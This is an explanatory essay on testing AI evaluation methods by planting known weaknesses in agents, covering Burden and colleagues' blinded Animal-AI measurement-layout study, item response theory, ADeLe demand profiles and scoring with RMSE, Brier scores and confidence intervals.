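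A designer can partly control how strong a weakness is by changing how strong the bias is in training. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the levels, and the larger the share, the less often the agents ran past the coin. But a small change in training can remove the weakness altogether. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to pursue coins anywhere. A designer who wanted an agent that skips half the coins might have to train many agents to get one.

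Each attempt takes a lot of training. The agents in *CoinRun* (2023), a study of ways to prevent this failure, trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps.

This route also gives the least certain ground truth. The designer knows what the agent trained on but has to infer what it learned. "Run to the end", "keep going right" and "head for the wall" all fit the training levels. Even the claim that the agent ignores the coin is hard to check, since it will sometimes run into a coin by accident. The standard agent in *CoinRun* did 3.63% better than the baseline in a test of whether agents pursued the coin. *CoinRun* points out that the agent may have gained this small advantage just by avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck.

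The designer is then in much the same position as the evaluator, trying to infer a cause from behaviour. Unlike the evaluator, though, the designer can change the training and see whether the behaviour changes. For example, to plant a habit of turning left in Animal-AI, a designer could train one agent on arenas where the reward always rolls left and a second on mirror images of those arenas. If the first agent keeps turning left when the reward rolls right, and the second does the opposite, the bias in training is very likely the cause. Researchers who plant behaviours in language models also do it through training, so they too have to confirm that the model learned what they intended.

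### Checking the planted weakness

Before an evaluator sees the agent, the designer has to confirm that the weakness is present and has the intended strength, and that the agent has no other weaknesses. The best comparison is with an agent that has the same design and training apart from the weakness.

A designer can check that a weakness is present by changing only what the agent should be unable to perceive or use, and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Rabinowitz and colleagues built such a test into their mazes. When an agent reached the marked square, the other objects had a one in ten chance of swapping places. An agent with a five-by-five window can see up to two squares away. A swap within that range made the agent much less likely to go back to where its preferred object had been. Swaps further away did not affect its next move, which confirmed the limit on its vision.

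Other restrictions would fail such a check. Hiding the barriers made no difference to the Space Invaders agent. *Neuroevolution of a Recurrent Neural Network for Spatial and Working Memory* (2021) describes a simulated robot that had to visit several reward paths without repeating any. Scrambling the signals from any one type of sensor had no significant effect on its performance. The comparison used the best robot from each of only five runs, so it could have missed a small effect. Still, a designer who assumed that disabling one type of sensor had impaired the robot would probably have been wrong.

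A designer can easily misjudge the strength of a weakness by measuring the restriction instead of its effect. Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained agents with windows of different sizes. From past behaviour, the observer network could easily distinguish blind agents from those with a window of three by three squares, but it distinguished little between agents with seven-by-seven and nine-by-nine windows. A designer who used those two larger windows as a moderate and a mild weakness would have planted nearly the same weakness twice. The ground truth should therefore include the measured pass rates as well as the window size.

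To look for side effects, the designer needs tasks that have nothing to do with the weakness. Let the drop on a set of tasks be the twin's pass rate minus the altered agent's pass rate. Then:

specific effect = drop on tasks that involve the weakness − drop on tasks that don't

Suppose the twin passes 95% of arenas with or without lava, and the altered agent passes 15% with lava and 94% without. The drops are 80 points with lava and 1 point without, so the specific effect is 79 points and the weakness is almost entirely specific to lava. If the altered agent passed only 70% of the arenas without lava, the drop there would be 25 points, and the designer would have to find out what else had gone wrong.

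Ruling out side effects takes far more testing than detecting the intended effect. A fall from 95% to 10% shows up in a handful of instances. The designer needs roughly 430 instances for each of the two agents to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 90% at the usual 5% significance level, and has to repeat this test for every ability the change might have affected.

Simulated agents need a simpler version of the check. A table of each agent's pass rates with and without each feature would have shown that the results of agents 7 and 20 did not match the published rules.

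### How a short memory can damage navigation

Agent 17 is the forgetful one among the simulated agents and has no other weakness. The analysts estimated its ability to navigate on flat ground at the maximum, the same as for the agent that passes everything.

A real agent with a short memory would probably not have such a clean profile. For example, an Animal-AI agent might see 60 degrees in front of it and remember only the last ten steps. If the reward is straight ahead behind a transparent wall, the agent has to turn aside and walk around the wall. At six degrees per step, a right-angle turn on the spot takes 15 steps, and the reward leaves the agent's view after about five. Ten steps later, just as the agent completes the turn, it forgets its last sight of the reward, and it still has to walk along the wall. It may well turn back, see the reward again, bump into the wall and start over.

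With invented but plausible pass rates, the designer's check might look like this:

| Task | Undamaged twin | Short memory, as intended | Short memory, as built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in view, straight path | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Reward behind a transparent wall, detour needed | 95% | 95% | 60% |
| Reward hidden briefly, straight path | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| Reward hidden for a long time, straight path | 95% | 10% | 10% |

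The second row shows the side effect. Nothing hides the reward at the start, so this would normally be a control task, yet the agent does 35 points worse than its twin. An evaluator who reported poor navigation would have described the agent's behaviour correctly, but the scoring would count that report as a false alarm if the ground truth listed only poor memory.

Removing an agent's memory can change how it moves in ways its designers don't foresee, as happened with Rabinowitz and colleagues' agents. Those with both sight and memory explored the interior of the maze and looked for the marked square. Those without memory took objects as they came across them and found their way by following walls. Although all the memoryless agents had the same design, some kept the wall on their right and others on their left. The researchers learned of this only when the observer network sorted the memoryless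 agents into two groups. Each of these agents had picked up an unintended directional habit that an evaluator could mistake for a planted side bias. Designers have to check every trained agent individually, because the same design can produce different side effects.

Damaging a network's memory after training doesn't solve the problem. In the study of the simulated robot, scrambling the recurrent connections, which carry information from one step to the next, significantly reduced performance. But those connections also carry anything else the network keeps between steps, including any plan for the route, so forgotten locations may not be the only cause of the drop.

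Poor memory is easier to separate from poor navigation in a hand-written agent, because the program can store the reward's location and the planned route separately and delete only the location when time runs out. The agent can then finish a detour after the location is deleted. With a trained network, the designer may be unable to separate the two kinds of memory, in which case the ground truth should include poor navigation as well as poor memory.

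### The four routes compared

A team that needs dozens of profiles can simulate them all, then build a few agents that carry out real tasks. Running these agents tests whether the evaluation method still works on trajectories and on failures that result from an agent's actions instead of random sampling.

| Route | Control over the weakness | Realism | Cost | What evaluators can test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
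| Simulate the results | Exact: the designer sets the probability of passing each instance | Low: no agent acts, and each result is an independent draw | Very low: free online computing was enough for 30 agents | Scores |
| Write the policy by hand | High: the designer knows the rules but has to measure the pass rates | Moderate: the agent acts, but rigidly | Low to moderate: programming and running time, no training | Scores, trajectories and the program itself |
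| Restrict or damage a trained agent | Moderate: the designer knows what changed but has to measure its effects, including side effects | High for agents that trained under the restriction, lower for those damaged afterwards | Low for each extra damaged copy; 160 million game steps for the Space Invaders agent that couldn't see its ship | Scores, trajectories and internals |
| Train on biased tasks | Low: the designer sets the training tasks but has to infer what the agent learned | High: the weakness arises through ordinary learning | High: 200 million time steps in one CoinRun study | Scores, trajectories and internals |

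## Inferring the weakness without knowing the answer

Burden and colleagues split into two teams so that the people looking for the weaknesses would not know what they were. Team A wrote the 30 failure profiles and simulated the results. Team B built a statistical model and applied it to the results to infer each agent's type and main weakness, how erratic it was and whether it had object permanence. Team B did not know exactly which types of agent to expect.

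### What blinding removes and what it leaves

Analysts who know the planted weakness can unintentionally bias their results towards it. They may add a feature to the model because they know it matters, rerun only the analyses that gave a wrong answer, or count a borderline estimate as a hit. Blinding prevented Team B from doing this. If its members had known that agents 7 and 8 react to the colour of a wall, for example, they would probably have put colour in the model.

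The two teams were not independent, despite the blinding, because their members belonged to one group of authors and all knew the O-PIAAGETS battery and the abilities and biases that affect results on it. Team A planted weaknesses involving lava, ramps, eyesight, memory and left-right bias, and Team B's model had a separate quantity for each. Some of this overlap comes from the tasks, since anyone who looked at the arenas would think of lava, but colleagues who share a theory of what makes a task hard also tend to plant the weaknesses the others look for. Profiles written by people outside the group would have made a stricter test.

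Team B also had an advantage that evaluators of real agents lack. Team A wrote its rules using recorded features of the instances, and Team B could use the same records. A real agent may fail because of something nobody recorded.

### From a profile to a prediction

Team B's model is a measurement layout, a network of quantities in which arrows show what depends on what. It starts from nine features of an instance and nine unknowns that make up the agent's capability profile: seven abilities, a left-right bias and a noise level. Formulas called linking functions combine the features and the profile into a probability of passing.

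Most of the formulas compare an ability with a demand:

chance of meeting a demand = σ(ability − demand), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. An agent whose ability equals the demand has a 50% chance of meeting it. The chance is 88% if the ability exceeds the demand by two units, and 12% if it falls short by two. Ability has the same units as the demand, so the layout measures memory in seconds and navigation on flat ground in units of distance. For eyesight, the demand is 5 minus the size of the reward, because smaller rewards are harder to see.

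Lava, ramps and platforms are either present or absent, so they have a simpler formula:

chance of coping = 1 − (1 − ability) × presence

Presence is 1 if the arena contains the hazard and 0 if it doesn't. Agent 6 passes 10% of the arenas with lava, and Team B estimated its lava ability at 0.08. The formula therefore puts its chance of coping with lava at 8% in arenas that contain lava and 100% in arenas that don't.

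The left-right bias goes inside the formula for crossing flat ground:

chance of crossing = σ(navigation ability − distance + bias × side)

Side is 1 for a reward on the right, −1 for one on the left and 0 for one in the middle, so a bias to the right extends the agent's range on the right and shortens it on the left. For agent 12, which is biased to the right, Team B estimated a navigation ability of 52 and a bias of 6.3. These values make a crossing to the right almost certain at a distance of 50 units, while a crossing to the left has about a 1% chance. At 20 units, both are almost certain. But agent 12 passes only 30% of instances with the reward on the left, however near the reward is. The formula can represent the direction of this bias but not its effect at short distances, which is probably why the agent's estimated noise is 0.35, compared with 0.02 for agent 6.

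An agent with perfect eyesight still fails if it can't climb the ramp to the reward. Psychometricians, who study mental measurement, call such abilities non-compensatory, because a surplus of one can't make up for a lack of another. The layout therefore multiplies the chances:

navigation = flat ground × ramps × platforms × lava

chance of meeting every demand = navigation × eyesight × object permanence

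A sum would suit abilities that can replace one another, such as recognising a person by face or by voice.

Object permanence has the most complicated formula, because the layout assumes that it depends on memory:

memory = σ(memory ability − seconds hidden)

object permanence = memory × σ(object-permanence ability − positions × seconds hidden)

Positions are the other places where the reward could be. If nothing is hidden, the object-permanence term is 1 and has no effect. These formulas follow the description in the paper's main text. The appendix gives a different formula, which must contain an error because it would make agents with more object permanence less likely to pass.

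The last step allows for failures and successes that the features don't explain:

p(pass) = (1 − noise) × chance of meeting every demand + noise × (1 − average pass rate)

The model treats each result as a Bernoulli outcome, a single toss of a coin weighted by this probability. The profile and the features determine the probability when the noise is 0 and have no influence on it when the noise is 1.

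The noise term oddly uses the agent's average *failure* rate. Agent 3 passes 10% of instances at random, which would normally call for a noise level near 1, but here that would give it a 90% chance of passing. The model can only fit agent 3 by predicting that it fails nearly everything and adding a little noise. Team B's noise estimate of 0.11 matches this, since 0.11 × 0.9 is about 0.1. To predict so many failures, the model needed a low estimate for navigation on flat ground, which fell to 7.6 out of 56. Team B therefore listed flat-ground navigation as a possible weakness of an agent that fails at random.

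### From the results back to a profile

An evaluator has the results and wants the profile, so Team B had to use the layout in reverse. Bayes' rule makes this possible:

p(profile | results) ∝ p(results | profile) × p(profile)

The last factor is the prior, which is how plausible each profile is before anyone sees the results. Team B gave most abilities a flat prior, with every value in the range equally likely. The factor before it comes from the layout. For any candidate profile, the formulas give the probability of each pass and failure, and multiplying these gives the probability of the agent's whole record. Profiles that make the actual record more probable get more weight.

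Calculating the weights exactly would mean summing over every combination of nine unknowns, which is impractical. Team B instead used the No-U-Turn Sampler, an algorithm that moves through the space of possible profiles and visits each region in proportion to its weight. Each move depends on the slope of the probability, so the formulas have to be smooth, which is another reason to express "the agent needs both abilities" as a product. The team ran two chains of samples for each agent, discarded the first 1,000 steps of each as tuning and kept the next 1,000. The average of the samples is the estimate, and their standard deviation measures its uncertainty.

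The estimates can't be interpreted without their standard deviations. Agent 17, the forgetful agent, has an estimated memory of 2.7 seconds, with a standard deviation of only 0.07. Agent 2, which passes half of all instances at random, has a similar estimate of 2.4 seconds, but its standard deviation is 1.4. The flat prior would give the same figures for agent 2 with no data. Its noise level is 0.98, so its passes and failures carry almost no information about memory. Team B correctly concluded from this pattern that agent 2 was passing at random about half the time.

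People still had to judge how to describe the estimates in words. Agents 5 and 16 have almost identical estimates for left-right bias, −0.25 and −0.24, each with a standard deviation of about 0.24. Negative values mean left, yet Team B reported a slight bias to the right for agent 5 and a slight bias to the left for agent 16. Both estimates are about one standard deviation from zero, and a shift of a quarter of a unit hardly matters when rewards can be 56 units away. Deciding in advance how large and how certain an estimate must be to count as a weakness would prevent such mistakes.

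### How the forgetful agent came out

For agent 17, Team B's memory estimate of 2.7 seconds gives the following values for the memory term, shown beside those for agent 1, whose estimate is 4.8 seconds:

| Seconds hidden | Agent 17 | Agent 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.69 |

In a cup task, for example, a reward of size 2 might drop behind one of three barriers, 20 units away, and stay hidden for two seconds. The arena has a ramp but no lava. Agent 17's terms are 0.67 for memory, 0.95 for eyesight and close to 1 for everything else. It should therefore pass about 64% of the time, with nearly all of the expected failures due to memory.

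The layout can't represent an agent that always remembers for four seconds, because its logistic curve has a fixed slope and its memory scale ends just above four seconds. Agent 1 never fails, yet its column gives a memory term of only 0.69 after four seconds. Agent 17's memory is therefore best judged by comparison with agent 1's.

Team B found the planted weakness, but it also reported slightly weak object permanence. The estimate for that ability was 28, compared with about 50 for agent 1. Burden and colleagues explain that the layout makes object permanence depend on memory, so poor memory was partly mistaken for poor object permanence.

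This may have happened because the number of seconds hidden appears in the formulas for both demands, so a failure after a long wait can count against either ability. On a grid with eight holes, the reward could be in seven other places. If it stays hidden for four seconds, the demand on object permanence is 7 × 4 = 28. That equals agent 17's estimated ability, so the object permanence term is 0.5, and multiplying it by the memory term of 0.21 gives about 0.11. With 12 holes and the same wait, the demand is 44 and the predicted chance of passing is almost zero. With three cups, the demand is 8, so the memory term alone determines the prediction.

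With a lower object-permanence estimate, the model predicts more failures after long waits on the larger grids. If agent 17 passes only a tenth of the instances with a four-second wait, for example, a memory term of 0.21 is too high. Lowering the estimate to 1.8 seconds would correct this but also cut the memory term after one second from 0.85 to 0.69. Since the slope of the memory curve is fixed, a lower estimate can fit the results better even though nobody planted a weakness in object permanence.

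The battery probably did little to prevent the confusion. Agent 17 passes 79% of the 2,188 instances. If all its failures are on the 586 object-permanence tests, it passes only about a fifth of those. Most of them must then have waits too long for it, which leaves few tests with short waits that could distinguish a poor memory from a lack of object permanence.

The standard deviation of the object-permanence estimate is only 0.4, so the model precisely estimates a weakness that Team A did not intend. A standard deviation measures the uncertainty that remains if the layout is correct, so it does not show whether two abilities share a demand or a curve has the wrong slope.

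Agent 18 gets confused when there are many hiding places, and its estimated object permanence is also low, at 36. But its memory estimate is 4.8 seconds, the same as agent 1's. The number of hiding places affects only the demand on object permanence, so agent 18's failures don't lower its memory estimate. The layout separated the two abilities when a feature affected only one of them.

Some of these estimates exceed the upper limits printed in the paper, which are 4.4 seconds for memory and 48.4 for object permanence. Agent 1's estimates are 4.8 and about 50. The printed limits are 10% above the largest possible demands, which are 4 seconds and 44. Limits 20% above those demands, at 4.8 and 52.8, would fit the results better, and a flat prior from 0 to 4.8 would produce agent 2's memory estimate of 2.4 ± 1.4. Team B probably ran the model with the wider ranges. The order of the agents is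 the same with either range, but agent 17's object permanence is 58% of the maximum on the printed scale and 53% on the wider one.

### Averages, categories and grids

Simpler methods need fewer assumptions. An overall average needs almost none, but it hides the cause of an agent's failures and depends on the mix of instances. In *Not a Number*, Burnell, Burden and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that reaches the reward in half of 100 trials. If the agent then passes 1,000 added trials with the reward directly in front of it, its average rises to 95%, though it navigates no better than before.

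Scores by category give more detail than the overall average. Separate averages for tests and controls would show that agent 17 has trouble when the reward goes out of sight. But an agent without object permanence would show the same drop, and a category that mixes short and long waits hides the difference between them. A category's score also depends on its mix of instances, as the overall average does.

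Burnell and colleagues proposed putting one task feature on each axis of a grid, dividing both into bins and colouring each cell by the agent's pass rate. The grids distinguished two entrants to the Animal-AI Olympics that had fairly similar scores. Juohmaru did well when rewards were large and close and badly when they were small and distant, while Sparklemotion failed unpredictably across the whole grid.

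A grid of hiding time against number of hiding places might suit agent 17 better than the layout does. The agent's pass rate should fall as hiding time increases and stay level as the number of hiding places increases. An evaluator could see this without assuming any formula, as long as the battery included enough combinations of the two.

However, a grid shows only two features at a time. Nine features make 36 pairs, and checking all of them can still miss a weakness that appears only when three conditions coincide. A table of all nine would need 512 cells even if each feature had just two levels, which leaves about four instances per cell in this battery. The layout can work with so little data per combination because it assumes how the features combine, and the accuracy of its estimates depends on that assumption.

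Burnell and colleagues also measured how much the features improve prediction. When they forecast each result from the agent's overall accuracy, 33.6% of the forecasts were wrong. When they used a decision tree based on the reward's size, its distance and whether it was behind the agent, 20.6% were wrong. The comparison exaggerates the benefit, because the first method apparently guessed "pass" or "fail" at random in proportion to the agent's accuracy. When the researchers scored the predicted probabilities instead, the mean squared error fell only from 0.176 to 0.154.

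### Item response theory

Psychologists have a well-established way to estimate ability from individual test questions. Item response theory assigns an ability to each test-taker and a difficulty to each question, or item. One common version, which *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* sets out, is the two-parameter logistic model:

p(correct) = σ(a × (ability − difficulty))

Here *a* is the item's discrimination, which controls how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The measurement layout uses nearly the same formula, but its difficulty value comes from the instance itself, such as a reward that stays hidden for four seconds. Item response theory infers difficulty from how a population of test-takers did on the item.

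An evaluator can't estimate these difficulties from one agent's results. Agent 17's record contains 2,188 passes and failures, but the evaluator would have to estimate 2,188 difficulties from it as well as the agent's ability. A failure could mean that the item is hard or that the agent is weak, and the record doesn't show which. Once the evaluator has estimated the difficulties from a population of agents, they can use them to score a single new agent.

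Team B could have used the 30 synthetic agents as the population, but the difficulties would then have reflected Team A's choices. If Team A had made ten agents biased to the right and one to the left, rewards on the left would have come out as difficult. A single scale of difficulty also can't describe both kinds of agent, because what is hard for one is easy for the other. Multidimensional versions of the theory allow several abilities, but their scales still depend on the population.

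A scale that depends on the population tested causes fewer problems with people, whose abilities change little between generations, than with AI systems. The ADeLe Team, a group of researchers who favour fixed scales, argued in 2026 that this dependence makes item response theory unsuitable for tracking AI. They criticise the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI derives from many models' results on many benchmarks, saying that its scale shifts as new models and benchmarks arrive. They argue similarly against factor analysis, which explains correlations between test scores by a few hidden abilities. One factor analysis of language models found three abilities, another found only one, and Epoch AI found two with a related technique.

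These are good reasons not to use a population's scale as a fixed standard, but the population also provides information that the layout lacks. If many agents avoided red walls, instances with red walls would be rated difficult even if nobody had thought of colour. With a measurement layout, the evaluator doesn't need other agents, but the result depends on the designer's knowledge of the tasks.

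### Demand profiles for language models

Designing the object-permanence layout took detailed knowledge of the arenas. That approach would be hard to scale to language models, which face questions on almost any subject. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, had a language model judge the demands instead. They call their method ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". The paper appeared in *Nature* and shares several authors with the object-permanence study.

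The researchers wrote 18 rubrics, each describing levels of demand from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover other sources of difficulty, such as how unusual a question is. OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from existing benchmarks. A question about a character's false belief in a story might be rated level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

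To estimate one ability, the researchers keep only the questions where no other demand is higher than the demand for that ability. They plot a model's success rate against that demand and fit a logistic curve. The model's ability is roughly the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. Zhou and colleagues illustrate such profiles with a system whose four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2. It will probably fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is two levels too low.

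This procedure fits 18 separate curves, whereas the object-permanence layout estimates all the abilities jointly. It could therefore mix up abilities, as Team B's model did for agent 17. A question at level 4 for both logic and mathematical knowledge counts towards both curves, so a model that lacked only the knowledge might get a low score for logic too. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their curves depend on how the demands are correlated across the questions.

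GPT-4o's ADeLe ratings agreed well with a consensus of human raters, scoring 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting success on new tasks for models including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. For comparison, GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions in the whole set correctly, so always predicting success for GPT-4o on that set would be 71% accurate.

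However, accurate forecasts do not confirm the ability profiles. The best forecasts came from a separate machine-learning model trained on the demand levels. Zhou and colleagues scored forecasts by the chance that a question the language model got right received a higher forecast than one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. The trained forecaster scored 0.84 on average, and a formula that compared abilities with demands directly, much as the measurement layout does, scored 0.76. A forecaster that used only how unusual, how long and how guessable each question was, and none of the cognitive or knowledge demands, scored 0.74.

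The 15 language models are real ones with unknown ability levels, so the study can't show whether ADeLe recovers a known profile. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* comes closer, though it concerns tendencies more than abilities. Its researchers pushed six families of language models towards opposite ends of four scales, such as seeking or avoiding risk, and measured the shift. They used a two-sided version of the logistic formula because too much caution can cause failure, as can too little. The measurements detected the shifts, and estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks. But the test is weaker than one with a fully specified profile, because the researchers chose only the direction of each push and did not know in advance what level it would produce.

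A fuller check of ADeLe would take little work, because the annotated questions already exist. A designer could choose 18 ability levels, simulate answers to all 16,108 questions and see whether the fitted curves recover the same levels. A profile with strong logic and weak mathematical knowledge would test whether the method confuses the two.

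## Scoring whether the planted weaknesses were found

Burden and colleagues compared Team B's conclusions with the planted profiles in three ways. They judged whether Team B had described each agent correctly, measured the errors in the ability estimates, and tested the model's forecasts on unseen instances. Results for the same agent can be good on one measure and bad on another. For agent 23, which passes only the basic and cup tasks, the forecasts were almost perfect but the description was wrong.

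### Naming the weakness

Team B described around 75% of the 30 agents correctly, according to Burden and colleagues. They graded the descriptions on a colour scale from green to red and published no rule for turning colours into a percentage. The results differ greatly between classes:

| Class | Agents | What Team B found |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 5 | Recognised all five |
| Achilles heel | 11 | Named the planted weakness for six (6, 9, 11, 12, 13, 17), came close for three (7, 10, 18) and got two wrong (8, 14) |
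| Context-specific | 12 | Noticed that something was wrong with each, but never that the weakness followed task families |
| Fraudster | 2 | Credited both with object permanence |

The 75% must include some generous marking. It amounts to 22 or 23 of the 30 agents, but the reference and Achilles heel classes together contain only 16. Even if all 16 counted as correct, six or seven context-specific agents would have to count too. A strict marker who accepted only the five reference agents and the six clear successes among the Achilles heels would count 11 of the 30, or 37%. Neither figure is wrong, but readers need the marking rule to interpret either one.

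A detection rate also leaves out false alarms. Burden and colleagues' table has exceptions to their claim that when the model finds a real weakness, it doesn't add a second, nonexistent one. Team B correctly reported trouble with ramps for agent 9 and poor eyesight for agent 11, but added a slight bias to the right for both. It also added slightly weak object permanence to agent 17's poor memory. Team B reported at least one unplanted weakness for at least eight of the 18 agents that weren't context-specific.

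Team B marked seven of those eight false alarms as "slight", so a developer who ignored every weakness marked slight would have avoided those seven without losing any of the six clear successes. But that rule would work badly for agents with milder planted weaknesses.

### How much 30 agents can show

Burden and colleagues don't give a margin of error for the 75%. With 30 agents, the Wilson method gives a 95% interval of roughly 57% to 87%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) recommend this method for small sets of passes and failures in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. Much as one would test an evaluator with planted weaknesses, Bowyer and colleagues tested several methods on simulated datasets with known pass rates and counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate. The usual textbook interval, based on the normal distribution, did so too rarely. With 100 results, its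 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

The textbook interval fails completely for the fraudsters. Team B recognised neither of the two, so the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which shows no uncertainty at all. The Clopper-Pearson method, which Bowyer and colleagues consider too cautious for general use, gives 0% to 84%. The upper limit is 84% because a team with that true detection rate would still miss two fraudsters in a row about 2.5% of the time (0.16 × 0.16). The Wilson method gives an upper limit of 66%. When reasonable methods differ by 18 percentage points, there are too few data for an interval to be much use. The statistical software described by Arawjo (2026) in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* does not report any statistics on fewer than 15 items, and none of the four classes has that many agents.

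A larger set of agents wouldn't solve the main problem, which is that Team A chose the agents. An interval describes how a result might vary across samples from the same population, but Team A didn't draw these 30 failure profiles from a population. The overall rate depends on which agents it chose. If it had included ten more fraudsters and all had been missed, the rate would have been 56% instead of 75%. Ten more agents as easy to diagnose as agent 6 would have raised it to 81%.

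The agents aren't independent either. The 12 context-specific agents are six profiles in two versions each, agents 12 and 13 are mirror images, and both fraudsters use the same strategy. A method that fails on one member of a pair will probably fail on the other, so the 30 agents provide less evidence than 30 independent ones would.

An interval makes sense for a single profile. A designer could simulate agent 6 a hundred times with new random draws, have the evaluator analyse each record, and report how often the evaluator named lava. The population would then be the records that this profile can produce. Agent 15 is deterministic, so repeating the simulation would only produce the same record. Analysts working through 100 records for each of 30 agents would need a written rule for turning estimates into verdicts, and that rule would also remove the uncertainty about marking.

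### Errors in the ability estimates

A description is either right or wrong, or somewhere vaguely in between, whereas an ability estimate can be wrong by a measurable amount. Burden and colleagues calculated the root-mean-square error (RMSE) for each ability, after rescaling all the abilities to run from 0 to 1:

RMSE = √(average of (estimated ability − true ability)²)

They published it for all 30 agents and for the 13 whose profiles use only features the model included. The last column below is calculated from those two figures and was not published.

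| Ability | All 30 agents | 13 agents with features in the model | Other 17 agents (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Navigation on flat ground | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Eyesight | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Lava | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Platforms | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Ramps | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Memory | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

The errors for object permanence and platforms are less than half as large among the 13 agents as among all 30. This is good evidence that the model does better when it includes the features that matter. But the error for memory barely changes, and the error for eyesight rises from 0.16 to 0.24.

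Both columns use the same eyesight estimates because Team B didn't run an improved model for the 13 agents, so the figures differ only because they average over different agents. Burden and colleagues don't list the 13, but the profiles suggest they are the five reference agents and eight of the Achilles heels (6, 9 to 13, 17 and 18). None of the remaining 17 has a planted weakness in eyesight, and Team B estimated their eyesight at between 5.3 and 6 out of 6. If their true value is 6, the RMSE for these 17 is 0.03, which matches the calculated figure. Including them lowers the average error because their eyesight is easy to estimate.

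Nine of the 13 also have estimates close to 6, so nearly all the error must come from agent 11, which has poor eyesight, and from agents 2, 3 and 4, which pass at random or nearly so. The estimates for those three are 2.9, 2.9 and 4, with large standard deviations of about 1.7. Their true eyesight is also unclear. Team A specified agent 3, for example, as passing 10% of all instances, which is a pass rate rather than an ability level. To score the estimates, someone had to convert such rules into ability levels, and the RMSE depends on how they did it.

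An average can also hide whether the errors are spread across the agents or concentrated in a few, which a developer would want to know. The error for ramps is 0.27 among the 13 agents. If every estimate were off by about 0.27, the model would be mediocre at measuring this ability. But if one estimate were off by the full length of the scale and the other 12 were perfect, the error would be almost the same (√(1/13) = 0.28).

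A method that finds no weaknesses can still have a low average error. Suppose 29 of 30 agents have a perfect memory, scored as 1, and the other scores 0.5. A method that reported a perfect memory for all 30 would have an RMSE of only 0.09, even though it missed the only weakness. A table of errors should therefore list each agent's true and estimated values next to the averages.

### Forecasting unseen instances

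To test the forecasts, Burden and colleagues fitted the model to 80% of the instances and had it predict the agent's chance of passing each of the rest. They scored the predictions with the Brier score, the mean squared error of a set of probability forecasts:

Brier score = average of (forecast − result)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a pass and the result, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 gets 0.25. According to *Classifier Calibration* (2021), Glenn Brier pointed out when he proposed the score that a forecaster's best strategy is to give the probability they actually believe.

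The score splits into two parts. As *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) sets out, one first groups together all the instances that received the same forecast:

calibration = average of (forecast − group's pass rate)²

refinement = average of group's pass rate × (1 − group's pass rate)

The Brier score is the sum of two terms, calibration and refinement, and lower is better for both. Calibration measures whether the probabilities are right on average. It is zero if the pass rate equals the forecast in every group of instances that received the same forecast, so the agent would pass 70% of the instances with a forecast of 0.7. Refinement measures how well the forecasts separate passes from failures, and is zero if every group consists entirely of passes or entirely of failures.

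The measurement layout was compared with a forecaster that knows only the agent's average success rate and gives that probability for every instance. For agent 6, the probability is about 0.53. These forecasts are almost perfectly calibrated, because the agent passes about 53% of the held-out instances, but they don't distinguish arenas with lava from those without, so their Brier score is 0.250. The measurement layout's Brier score is 0.067, of which 0.011 is calibration and 0.056 is refinement.

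Because agent 6 is synthetic, one can also calculate the best score any forecaster could expect. Someone who knew the planted rule would forecast 0.95 without lava and 0.1 with it. Lava appears in about 49% of instances, so the expected score is 0.51 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.49 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 0.068. The layout therefore predicted agent 6 as well as the agent's designers could have.

For agent 5, the layout does worse than the average success rate, scoring 0.099 against 0.089. This agent fails one instance in ten at random, so no forecaster can expect to beat a constant answer of 0.9. The layout's calibration is worse, at 0.011 against 0.000. A more plausible cause than the one Burden and colleagues suggest is the fixed slope of the memory curve, which makes the layout predict failures after long waits. They suggest that there were too few instances to move the model from its prior to such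 a high success rate, which seems unlikely because about 1,750 instances are enough to estimate a 90% pass rate to within 1.5 percentage points. The fixed slope would also explain why the layout scores 0.022 for agent 1, against a perfect 0.

Forecasting from the layout beats forecasting from the average success rate for 21 of the 30 agents, ties for four (agents 2, 3, 4 and 7) and loses for five (agents 1, 5, 8, 15 and 16). Most of these nine agents either fail at random or fail so rarely that the average is already a good forecast. Over all 30 agents, the mean Brier score is 0.127 for the layout and 0.178 for the average.

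A win over the average may still be far from the best possible score. Agent 26 passes with a probability of 0.75 on basic, chick and grid tasks and 0.1 on cup tasks. The layout scores 0.229 and the average 0.248, which counts as a win. But a forecaster who knew the rule would score about 0.16, so the layout achieves only about a fifth of the possible improvement. For agent 6, the layout achieves all of the possible improvement. Evaluators can't calculate this share for a real agent because they don't know its true probabilities.

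Good forecasts and correct descriptions don't always go together:

| Agent | Planted weakness | Team B's description | Brier score: layout | Brier score: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Lava | Lava | 0.067 | 0.250 |
| 12 | Bias to the right | Bias to the right | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| 23 | Passes only basic and cup tasks | Weak object permanence, trouble with platforms | 0.012 | 0.250 |
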